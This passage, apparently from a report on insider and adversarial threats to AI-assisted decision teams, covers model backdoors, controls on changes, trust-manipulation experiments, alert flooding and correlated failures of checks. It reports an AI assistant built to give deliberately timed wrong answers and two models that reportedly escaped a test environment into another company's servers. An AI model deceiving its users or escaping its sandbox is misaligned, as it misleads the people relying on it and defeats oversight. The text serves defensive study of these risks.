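The defender in this experiment already had examples marked as triggers or non-triggers. A team that has never seen a yellow square on a roof has no such examples, but trigger inversion can supply some. In another of Kaneko's tests, examples found by inversion were good enough when the trigger consisted of up to eight phrases that had to appear together, but most runs failed with ten.

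A labeller can therefore plant a backdoor but can't protect it cryptographically. A training engineer might be able to do so, because they control the random numbers and the parameters. The proof also doesn't cover a data engineer who designs the training inputs around a secret key.

### Controls on changes and their costs

Since inspecting a finished model may not reveal tampering, a team also needs control over how people build and change it.

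*Signed artefacts* let software refuse any file that someone has altered since it was signed. If the former ByteDance colleagues are right, such a check would have exposed the altered language model the first time a program loaded it, unless the insider had also disabled the check. Signing takes very little computing time. Most of the work is in guarding the keys and signing everything that affects the output, including prompts and confidence thresholds. Signing does not detect tampering that happened before the file was signed.

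In *reproducible training*, a second party repeats the training with the same code, data and random numbers, then compares the two models. The comparison would reveal parameters that someone edited after training. Repeating the training costs about as much as the original run, which few organisations could afford for a large model. Even without tampering, the two runs tend to differ slightly because processors working in parallel add up numbers in varying order, and forcing the runs to match slows training down. The comparison does not detect poisoned data, because both runs use it.

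Rigged random numbers would also pass a check, so someone other than the trainer has to supply the numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, or that several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. They also consider mathematical proofs that the trainer ran the agreed program, but producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. Nor does a proof help a customer who hires the trainer for expertise, because there is then no agreed program to check.

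*Separation of duties* means dividing the work so that, for instance, the engineer who trains a model doesn't also choose the test data or install the model. A team of three may not have enough people for this. In larger teams it slows the work, and an insider can misuse the emergency account that these teams usually keep for urgent repairs.

*Two-person approval* requires a second person to agree to each change. If a team makes 40 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take up most of one person's working day. Reviewers in a hurry approve changes without reading them, and a reviewer who does this 30% of the time will let through about 30% of the sabotage, even without colluding with the saboteur. The software also has to refuse unapproved changes, because people can bypass a review process, as someone did at xAI.

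The risk of collusion depends heavily on who picks the reviewer. Suppose that one employee in 100 would knowingly approve a harmful change (another invented figure). If software picks the reviewer at random, a saboteur has a 1% chance of getting a willing reviewer. If the saboteur can choose among nine colleagues and knows whom to ask, the chance of finding one is 1 − 0.99⁹, or nearly 9%. Random selection is an easy improvement, but it fails if a manager puts pressure on both people, or if both rely on the same false description of the change.

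*Logging* records who changed what and when. It prevents nothing by itself, and Wang's command ran for 17 hours before anyone acted. A log needs an alarm for drastic actions such as mass deletion, and it must be stored where the people it covers can't edit it. File dates don't meet that standard because anyone with enough permissions can reset them, as the document about ByteDance alleges. Someone also has to read the alarms, and staff may resent the surveillance. A training engineer and a log administrator who work together can defeat these safeguards, which is a reason to keep a copy of the log with an outside party. Bait tasks can help expose a compromised team member whom the logs miss.

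### Is an AI agent an insider?

Companies now give AI agents accounts and permissions much like those of employees. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He reasoned that anyone or anything capable enough to be useful may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control once it has access to important systems, though he did not accuse the models of malice. Companies already check powerful employees' identities, limit their privileges and log what they do, and he wants similar controls for models, placed outside the model itself. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task, and no model to check its own work.

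Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, had made a similar case in August, arguing that agents use legitimate credentials and improvise. His example was an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* also describes the incident. It doesn't fit the insider label very well, because the models had legitimate access to OpenAI's test environment but were outside intruders to Hugging Face.

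The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) objects that Nadella's advice leaves the cost and liability with the buyers of AI, while Microsoft is a leading seller of it. Nadella does say that a company remains responsible for the models it uses, whatever the provider's assurances. That is reasonable advice to a buyer, but it does not settle what the seller owes if the model was faulty on delivery.

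Calling an agent an "insider" can also draw attention away from the people involved. The threat of dismissal or prison deters some employees, and a court could read Wang's messages to establish what he intended. Neither method applies easily to a model. When an agent changes a threshold it should have left alone, investigators need to know who gave it permission to do so and whether someone planted the instruction it followed. Those questions are harder to overlook if "insider" refers only to people. A company can still limit and log the agent's actions as strictly as Nadella proposes.

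Comparing models to employees is most misleading for two-person approval. Two employees may be careless or dishonest independently of each other, but two copies of a model have the same parameters, so a backdoor or planted instruction that works on one will probably work on the other. The second approval therefore adds very little protection. Models from different companies would be a better pair, though they too may fail together if they were trained on the same poisoned data.

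## Attacks aimed at the operator's trust and attention

An attacker can also target the person who checks the machine's output. If the image cell's detector is good at finding trucks, an enemy gains a lot by getting the analyst to ignore it, but if someone has already tampered with the detector, the enemy wants the analyst to keep believing it. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the case at hand, and an attacker can benefit from pushing trust below or above that level. An attacker can also keep the analyst too busy to check anything properly, without changing how much the analyst trusts the machine.

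### Making people abandon a good model

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, studied an attacker who wants people to stop using a model that works. They recruited 225 people online to sort bird photographs into nine kinds, such as sparrow and gull, with help from a model that was right 96% of the time. For each photograph, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's and then gave a final answer.

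The first 16 photographs included five that the researchers had altered to make the model name the wrong bird. For some participants, they chose the five at random. For others, they chose photographs on which people were likely to feel sure of their own answer. They identified these from an earlier test with 179 other people, treating wide agreement about a bird as a sign of confidence. The last ten photographs contained no attacks, and the model got all ten right, so any participant who overruled it was wrong.

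Participants who had seen the model fail on the easy birds agreed with it less often on those last ten photographs than those who had seen it fail on random ones. If the timing of the attacks had no effect, the chance of a difference at least this large would be 3.1% (p = 0.031). Stated trust was also lower, though less clearly (p = 0.07). It made no noticeable difference whether the model's wrong answer was a random bird or the one least like the bird in the picture.

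The explanation builds on earlier findings about people who use a model without finding out the right answers. They tend to judge it by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. Someone who is certain that a bird is a gull can see that "sparrow" is wrong, but on a difficult photograph the same mistake may seem helpful. In the image cell, a box around a haystack in full sunlight would probably reduce the analyst's trust in the detector more than a box around a blurred shape under trees. Lu and colleagues suggest that defenders take extra care to protect the easy cases, or plant bait among them to catch an attacker.

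The effect was small, since timing accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how often participants agreed with the model. It also disappeared on a narrower measure, how often participants switched answers on photographs where their first answer differed from the model's. That is arguably the better measure of reliance, because someone who already agrees with the model doesn't need to trust it. Every participant saw five attacks, so the experiment compares two kinds of timing but doesn't show how much trust the attacks destroyed overall.

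Lu and colleagues then designed a program that decides when to attack. It estimates a person's trust from how often they have accepted the model's answers, and weighs the likely loss of trust against the downside of another attack, such as the risk of discovery. When that downside was moderate, the program did better than attacking always, never, at random or only on easy cases. The people it attacked were simulated, though some simulations used data from the bird experiment.

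### An assistant that learns when to give wrong answers

An attacker who wants people to accept wrong answers has to limit how many they give, because each one that people notice makes the next less likely to work. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, built an AI assistant that limits its wrong answers in this way. Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of trivia with the assistant, without being told that it would start giving wrong answers deliberately.

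In each round, the players picked a difficulty level and answered the question separately. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question in a chat, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted. The team scored the points it had placed on correct answers, and then the players learned which answer was right. In one chat, a player who had no idea about a question on English counties settled on the assistant's choice and gave that as the only reason.

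For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In each of the other 15, an attack program decided whether the assistant should answer correctly. When the program chose a wrong answer, it copied one from the player with the best record so far, which gave the wrong answer credible support.

The researchers tried two versions of the program, which differed in how they predicted trust. The first used a formula from psychology, in which a player's trust in the assistant, t, follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1:

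t ~ Beta(1 + a·s, 1 + b·f)

Here s and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers the assistant has given so far, and a and b set how much weight the player gives to each. The average of this distribution is

(1 + a·s) / (2 + a·s + b·f)

Suppose a wrong answer weighs twice as much as a right one, so a = 1 and b = 2 (invented values). After one right answer, average trust is 2/3, or about 0.67, and a wrong answer then cuts it to 2/5 = 0.40. After eight right answers, average trust is 9/10 = 0.90, and a wrong answer cuts it only to 9/12 = 0.75. Because a wrong answer reduces trust less after a long good record, the attacker has a reason to behave well at first.

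The formula counts mistakes but ignores when they happened, so in round 20 an error from round 2 counts as much as a recent one. The second version of the program used a small neural network instead. It learned from earlier games to predict how players would divide their points, given the current round and everyone's record over the previous five rounds. Both versions planned by comparing what would probably follow from a right answer and from a wrong one. The formula version looked ahead to the end of the game, and the network version looked ahead five rounds.

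| Attack program | Teams | Score compared with the same teams' honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 12 | Lower, but possibly by chance (p = 0.12) |
| Neural network | 13 | Lower (p < 0.01) |

The network also did more damage than the formula (p < 0.05). The p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that the formula-based attack was harmless, because there were only 12 teams. In the 2025 version of the paper, though, the formula's predictions of how players would divide their points were less accurate than assuming equal shares. The abstract of the version published at ICLR in 2026, *Learning to Lie*, describes the formula more favorably, as not too far behind the network.

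Players lost trust in the assistant as the network's attack went on, putting fewer and fewer points on its answers, a trend very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late, after the team had already lost a lot of points. The players also did not clearly learn whom to believe instead, since they did not shift their points towards their best teammate or away from their worst. One possible reason is that the assistant tended to agree with the best player, which made that player look worse too.

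### What a trivia game can and cannot show

The experiment compares each team with itself, and no team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness or harder questions could explain the lower scores. Both explanations seem unlikely, because in the 375 rounds that the paper breaks down by difficulty, the mix of questions hardly changed and average accuracy rose slightly, from about 42% to 45%.

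An assistant that is right 75% of the time is probably the best player on the team, so the team would have lost points even if the assistant had just started guessing. The experiment shows that a good adviser can do harm by turning hostile, but not that the teams ended up worse off than they would have been without an assistant, or that careful timing did more damage than the same number of wrong answers given at random.

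The game differs most from real work in its instant feedback. The players learned within the round that the assistant had been wrong, and they still lost points because of the attack. An analyst who confirms a vehicle may wait days to find out whether it was there, and may never find out about a vehicle that the detector missed. Without that information, the detector's record still looks good to the analyst, who could lose trust in it much later than the players did in the assistant, if at all.

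Delay also hurts the attacker. The attack programs needed the right answer and everyone's record after every round, and the researchers believe this makes their method largely ineffective outside the laboratory. An insider who can read the log of what the analyst confirms and rejects would have only some of this information, because the log shows whether the analyst still accepts the detector's boxes but not which boxes were correct.

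The researchers also gave the game records and chats to several language models and had them divide the points. They warned the models that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose, but the attack still lowered every model's score. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step before answering, lost the most, partly because DeepSeek-R1 had been doing so well before the attack. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) has since used data from the game to study the use of language models to detect a hostile teammate.

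### Early attacks, late attacks and who decides in between

Fan and colleagues used a simpler model of trust to work out when an attacker should strike. After each task, the person's reliance on the machine, R, becomes an average of its old value and a new score, r:

R(new) = α·R(old) + (1 − α)·r

r = γ·D + (1 − γ)·I

D is how well the machine seemed to do on the last task, and I covers everything else that affects reliance, such as self-confidence, risk and time pressure. The weight γ sets the balance between D and I, while α sets how slowly reliance changes. The person accepts the machine's answer if R is at or above a threshold, and otherwise decides alone.

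Consider ten tasks and one attack. The error rate is 1 when the person accepts an attacked answer, 0.1 when the person decides alone and 0.2 when the person accepts an ordinary answer from the machine. Suppose also that the person trusts the machine at the start and that a single attack ends this trust for good. The share of wrong decisions is then

- attack on the first task: (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19
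- attack on the last task: (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.28

The attack causes exactly one error in both cases. The gap of 9 × (0.2 − 0.1) / 10 = 0.09 comes entirely from who decides the other nine tasks. After an early attack, the person takes over and makes half as many mistakes as the machine would have, so the attack leaves the team better off. With a late attack, the machine decides the first nine tasks.

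The order reverses if the machine is more accurate than the person. If the machine errs 5% of the time, the late attack gives an error rate of (1 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.145, which is less than the 0.19 from the early attack. The same applies to the bird experiment, where the model was wrong only 4% of the time, if people are worse than the model at identifying birds. If people on their own were wrong 30% of the time (an invented figure), the error rate over ten tasks would be 37% after an early attack and about 14% after a late one. Whether an attacker should destroy trust or preserve it therefore depends on whether the person or the machine makes fewer mistakes.

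The assumption that trust never returns matters too. If the person went back to the machine after three tasks alone, the early attack would score (1 + 3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.25, and most of the gap would be gone. Fan and colleagues do let trust recover when they consider an attacker who can strike twice:

| Tasks attacked | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| First two | 0.19 |
| Last two | 0.27 |
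| First and last, with three tasks decided alone after the first attack | 0.33 |

Attacking the last two tasks does slightly less harm than attacking only the last one (0.27 against 0.28), because by the tenth task the person has stopped listening. Two attacks spaced well apart do the most harm. Two was also the most effective number of attacks in the ten-task simulation, where more attacks added nothing or made the attacker's results worse.

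How well spacing out attacks works depends on small numerical differences. In one set of runs, reliance starts at 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and α is 0.8. An attacked task scores 0.3 and a normal one 0.7. Counting only the machine's performance, one attack lowers reliance to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, exactly the threshold, so the person still accepts the next answer. An immediate second attack lowers it to 0.62, after which normal tasks can raise it towards 0.70 but never reach it. If the threshold were 0.71, a single attack on the first task would permanently end reliance, and the attacker would gain nothing from waiting.

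The simulated attacker also knows exactly how the person decides, and the attacks never fool the person directly. The calculation's results follow from its assumptions, so they can explain why timing might matter but not how quickly real analysts lose or regain trust.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades*, by the same three researchers, reports an experiment with real people on an attacker who controls the explanation that comes with a machine's answer. The answer is already wrong, and the attacker uses a language model to write a convincing justification to keep people from noticing.

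The 205 participants came from a US university and an online work site. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, with an AI's answer and a short explanation for each question. Thirty of the AI's answers were wrong and ten were right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for the rating, such as the explanation itself, their own knowledge or their general view of AI.

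The researchers define the *trust miscalibration gap* as

ΔT = average trust in wrong answers with hostile explanations − average trust in right answers with honest explanations

People who could always tell right answers from wrong ones would produce a large negative gap. A gap of zero means that people trust wrong answers as much as right ones, and a positive gap means that they trust wrong answers more.

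The paper's introduction describes the overall trust gap as positive, but its averages are slightly negative, with trust about 0.37 points lower over all questions when the answer was wrong. The gap nearly vanished in the 65% of ratings that participants based on the explanation, and was positive in some subjects and on hard questions.

| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
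| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Based on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

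Participants were good at marking down wrong answers on easy questions but bad at it on hard ones, where they needed help. The medical results are a reason for caution about medical decision aids, but the participants were not doctors, who would know more of the answers.

Explanations that used citations and statistics also raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually did better than flattery or sympathy. The largest gap for any style, +0.91, came from explanations that combined citations and statistics with a neutral tone and visual emphasis. That figure is probably too high. The researchers tested 126 combinations of style with about 7,500 ratings, an average of about 60 each, and the largest of so many noisy results is usually inflated by chance.

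The figure of −0.06, on which the paper's main claim rests, may also be skewed, because participants chose their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a wrong answer could give their own knowledge as the reason, which would remove that rating from the explanation group. The remaining ratings would come disproportionately from people who hadn't noticed anything wrong. The figure of −0.37 for all ratings avoids this problem, and it suggests that people could tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat, though not very well.

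The gap also compares trust in wrong answers with trust in right ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of persuasive explanations. A gap near zero may only reflect a hard question. Participants rated their trust without having to act on it, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have followed the wrong answers. Reliance could be higher than the ratings suggest, because people tend to follow automated advice even without an attacker (automation bias).

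Trust changed much more slowly in the experiment than in the simulation, where a single attack could end it. In the experiment, whether the previous answer was right or wrong made almost no difference to trust in the current one (0.01 points). Trust fell by 0.005 points per question over the whole session, or about 0.2 points in 40 questions, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong. In the trivia game, by contrast, trust in the hostile assistant dropped clearly within 15 rounds.

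Feedback is a likely reason for the difference. The trivia players learned the right answer after every round, whereas the procedure in *When AI Persuades* doesn't mention telling participants whether an answer was right. People seem to lose trust when they find out about errors, and very little when they don't recognise them. If so, an attacker has less need to limit wrong answers in a job where operators learn the right answer late.

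*When AI Persuades* also reports that trust fell to about 2 after ten "detected" attacks in a row. But an attack counted as detected whenever a participant gave a rating of 1 to 3, so the people with long streaks were those who had been giving low ratings all along. The result may reflect these participants' suspicion more than the effect of repeated attacks.

As a defence, the researchers propose, but have not tested, software that checks every number and citation in an explanation and marks those it can't verify. It would catch invented references, which seem to be among the most persuasive features, but not real references to documents an attacker planted.

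### Using up the team's attention

People can check only a limited number of cases in an hour, so an attacker can overload them with work. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the *sponge attack*, an input that makes a model use far more time or energy than usual. In one case it cites, such an input increased the response time of Microsoft's translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. An ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms a service with requests, so the operator can limit how many each user sends. A sponge attack gets around that limit because it needs no extra requests.

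Tag and colleagues extend the idea to people under the name "dual denial of decision". Many systems refer a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. An attacker can exploit this with inputs that lower the model's confidence, without having to make it give a wrong answer. This may take a smaller change than an evasion attack. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, an image of a vehicle scored 3, and the attacker had to change each input by more than 0.03 to push the score below zero. If the system referred every score under 0.5 to a person, a change of just over 0.025 would be enough. An organisation can rent more computers within minutes, but finding more trained analysts takes longer.

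At an airport, automated gates compare travellers' faces with their passports and send doubtful cases to an officer. An attacker who disturbs the cameras could send large numbers of ordinary travellers to the officers, leaving them less time for everything else. A hospital's imaging software might highlight the wrong part of a scan, leading a doctor to spend time there and order unnecessary tests. A car that keeps handing control back to its driver is more dangerous, because the driver may have to react at high speed to an obstacle that isn't there.

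Tag and colleagues did not test these scenarios in an experiment, and they leave the question of how vulnerable teams are to future research. They do cite findings that performance declines noticeably during demanding tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes, which suggests that an attacker could do harm well before the end of a shift.

*Alarm flooding* is a cruder way to use up attention: the attacker sets off many false alarms. Security analysts already face a similar problem. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which built a platform for experiments on analysts, reports that network intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, and that analysts may have to go through hundreds or thousands of false alarms. It also cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common.

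Suppose a system raises 1,000 alarms a day, of which 50 are real. An attacker who sets off another 1,000 false alarms halves the share of real ones from 5% to 2.5%. The attacker's intrusion may still raise an alarm, but that alarm is one of 2,001, and the analysts have even more reason to expect any given alarm to be false. The detector works as well as before, so no test of the model would reveal a problem.

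In the image cell, decoys could have the same effect. Suppose the analyst can check 60 boxes an hour and 50 arrive. If decoys add another 20 an hour, the backlog grows by ten an hour. After six hours, 60 boxes are waiting, so a new box marking a real truck will wait an hour for its turn, and the truck may be gone by then.

The analyst can keep up by spending about 51 seconds on each box instead of a minute, but may make more mistakes. The cell can also raise the detector's confidence threshold to remove doubtful boxes. In the earlier example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 removed 30 of every 90 real vehicles from the screen. By prompting the cell to make this reasonable change, the attacker would hide a third of the vehicles without touching any of them.

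A flood is easier to notice than a missing box. A team that records how many cases go to a person each hour will see a sudden jump and can investigate it before changing any settings. A slow increase over several weeks would be harder to tell from ordinary growth in the workload. The phishing detector described earlier, which passes its uncertain cases to security analysts, would be vulnerable to both kinds of increase.

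Uncertain results can also affect trust. Tag and colleagues point out that when a system produces many low-confidence answers, some right and some wrong, people may keep relying on it when they shouldn't, or give up on it and lose its benefits. The attacker in the bird experiment also wanted people to give up on the system, but here the cause would be overwork instead of obvious mistakes.

Tag and colleagues propose monitoring the person as well as the machine as a defence. Wearable sensors could estimate workload and stress, and occasional questions with known answers could show whether the person is still paying attention. Analysts may not welcome sensors that report their stress to an employer. The researchers also suggest that a system could respond to overload by suppressing interruptions or giving the person more automated help. More automated help is risky during an attack, because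 an attacker could flood the analyst to make the system hand more work to the model, which the attacker may also be deceiving. Calling in a second analyst would cost more, but it would keep a person checking the results.

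## How a subverted component makes the whole team fail

A painted roof, a poisoned training set and a raised threshold can all leave the image cell with no box around a truck driving down the road. Published taxonomies mostly sort failures by cause. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) separates intentional failures, which an attacker provokes, from unintentional ones, where the system's output is formally correct but unsafe. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) covers technical causes of real-world harm, such as concept drift, a gradual change in the right answer for a given input. These categories help an investigator, but an analyst who has just missed a truck knows only what was on the screen and doesn't know the cause yet.

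### What the team experiences

| Failure | What the analyst sees | What the analyst can question |
|---|---|---|
| Target never shown | An empty road | Nothing |
| False alarm | A box around a haystack | The box |
| Distorted ranking | A plausible order | The order, by rereading the reports |
| Confident wrong label | "Truck, 98%" beside a tank | The label, if the picture is clear |
| Slow drift | Slightly fewer boxes each month | No single output |
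| Sound system switched off | Raw footage only | The decision to switch it off |

A missing target is the hardest of these to catch. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students do a simplified flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events needing a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, though accurate gauges and a map still showed them. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six on average (2.44 events), while those without it missed 3% (0.18 events). The report's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, which would mean they missed 35%. The students only had to glance at another part of the screen to catch the events, whereas an analyst would have to search hours of footage to find a missing target.

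A person can question a confident wrong label, but may have to look beyond the machine's output to do so. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky detective accused of relying solely on a face-recognition match to identify a man as a check-fraud suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges after the man showed that he was not at the bank at the time. According to the complaint, the department's own policy treats a match only as a lead.

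When a model drifts slowly, each day's output looks much like the day before's, and relying on the model can delay discovery of the drift. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated a model that predicts patients' risk while software monitors it for a decline in accuracy. Untreated patients are more informative for this monitoring because treatment changes what happens to a patient. In one simulation, doctors followed the model closely, which left the software with mostly patients whose risk had changed little, and the alarm came much later. In another, more trust in the model made little difference and may have made the alarm come earlier.

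When a team switches off a reliable system, as the attackers in the bird experiment wanted, it loses everything the system would have found. The team may never count those losses because it is no longer running the system.

### Why a second check may add little

The usual remedy for an unreliable check is another check. The share of manipulated cases that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

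Suppose each check misses 20% of manipulated cases. If they are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they depend on the same altered feed, and whatever fools one also fools the other, both miss 20%. Of 1,000 manipulated cases, 40 get through with independent checks and 200 with fully dependent ones, where the extra check has achieved nothing. This is common-cause failure. Most real pairs lie somewhere between, and for two checks with the same miss rate p the share is

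p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always fail together. At ρ = 0.25, both miss 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 8%, twice the share for independent checks.

Two analysts who watch only the same screen will make the same error when the box is missing from it. But adding a second person can fail to help even when the evidence is visible. Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, again with six unannounced events. Participants missed an average of 1.85 events, or 31%, with no detectable difference between individuals and pairs. If two people had each missed 31% of events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. The partner also had to solve multiplication problems, so a partner with no other task might have helped more.

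One reason may be that people leave some of the work to each other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments with a simulated chemical plant in which people checked the automation less often when they worked in pairs than when they worked alone. In one experiment, the two members of a pair together did not check statistically significantly more of the automation's decisions than one person working alone.

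Two models can also share errors because they have similar training data, overlapping input variables or a common foundation model (a general model from which developers build specialised ones), according to *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tended to agree more on their errors than weaker ones did. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An analyst who asked both would have taken their agreement on nearly all of those questions as confirmation.

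Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on each answer. If 15 independent models were each right 80% of the time, their majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions. The vote in the study was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

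Using models from different suppliers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' wrong answers, the value used in the 8% example. Choosing models from different families reduced their shared error by at most 1.8 points. This finding concerns ordinary errors, so it isn't evidence against using a second supplier's model to guard against a backdoor.

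An analyst who sees only the model's crop of an image is in a weaker position than any of these pairs. Suppose the screen shows only a small square around each detection. An inflatable truck may look right in its square, even though the full frame would show that no tracks lead to it. A truck that the detector misses gets no square, so even a skilled, careful analyst misses every such truck. Showing the full frame helps with the inflatable truck, but it helps with the missed truck only if the analyst also receives frames without detections.

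A shared record can have the same effect on a much larger organisation. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to that account, US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, though satellite images had shown a playground and separating walls for years. Some analysts had noticed, but their finding never reached the main targeting database, so anyone who checked the target there would have found it confirmed.

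Another failure was that commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, as Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The part AI played is disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, but Bloomberg's sources described heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described the question as unresolved in October. None of these accounts involves an enemy changing the record, but a false entry would have reached the same people.

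### How a mistaken confirmation becomes a training label

Many teams retrain their models on people's decisions about the models' output. In the image cell, the detector puts a box around a decoy, the analyst confirms it, and a program saves the photograph with the label "vehicle". The next version of the detector learns from that label, so it boxes similar decoys with more confidence, which gives the analyst more reason to confirm them. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) warns of this loop, in which people who rely too much on a model feed its output back to it as training data.

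Through the loop, an outsider who can only change the scene also gains some influence over the training data, and the analyst has approved the false label. Hiding a vehicle can also affect training. If nobody notices the truck, the program may save the frame as an empty road and train the next detector to ignore such trucks.

How fast the error grows depends on how the program labels the pictures nobody reviews. Suppose the cell collects 1,000 pictures of one kind of decoy. The analyst reviews 100 and confirms 60 as vehicles. The detector, trained on those answers, gives the other 900 a confidence of 0.6. If the program labels everything above 0.5 as a vehicle, all 900 get the wrong label, and the share of wrong labels rises from 60% to (60 + 900) / 1,000 = 96%. If it labels a random 60% of them as vehicles, to match the detector's confidence, the share stays at 60%.

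*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found a similar pattern in experiments on images and language. Retraining a model on its own outputs could make it more useful but also amplify its biases, and models that behaved like the random labelling in the example were often more stable. But stability only stops the error from growing, and 60% of the decoys in the example still have the wrong label. The loop can also help the team when the analyst rejects decoys.

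A false label from one antivirus company can spread to others. The security firm Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, marked ten of them as malicious and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a site that shows many companies' verdicts on a file. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* reports that after ten days, up to 14 other companies were also flagging the ten files. Some of those detections may have come from over-sensitive scanners, but copying clearly influenced the results, and each new detection looked like independent confirmation to the next company.

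AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) criticizes "copycat behaviour" among vendors that still assume a file must be malware because others detect it. Attackers can also exploit this copying. According to Security Affairs, Kaspersky blamed an unknown third party for a coordinated attack that made security products flag legitimate programs, including the Steam games client. Schneier's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* describes an allegation by two former employees that Kaspersky itself planted false verdicts for rivals to copy.

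A decision aid can amplify an error without any retraining if it reads reports that people wrote after reading its output. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulated this over three rounds. Each round added one report from the model and one to three human reports that repeated it without new evidence, with more repetitions when the model was more confident. Training models to give less weight to reports with a common origin cut the resulting errors by 65% to 91%. The people in this test were simulated, and a real team would first need to know which reports had a common origin.

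### A false alarm that spread after people caught it

On 20 October 2025, a system called Omnilert, which looks for guns in school camera footage, raised an alert about a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland. He was holding a bag of chips. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05–7:06: Three safety officials review it and cancel it.
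- 7:17: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Police drew their guns on the student even though human reviewers had rejected the alert within two minutes. The alert had also gone to people outside that review, and 15 people received it, according to a state inspector general's report described by The Banner. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video. On a phone screen, zooming in on the student's hand could hide the cancellation message. By the time the alert reached the officers, it had become a report of a person with a weapon, which left out that software had raised the alert and people had rejected it.

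Extra people reduce false alarms only if they all have to agree, and they add risk when each can act alone. If each of 15 recipients had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of missing the cancellation and calling the police, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. Nobody attacked the system at Kenwood, but someone who wanted to provoke an armed response would not have needed to deceive the three reviewers.

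A missed detection leaves much less evidence than a false alarm. An Omnilert system failed to detect the gun used in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

### Telling an attack from a fault

Even after the investigation at Kenwood, people disagreed about the cause. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand.

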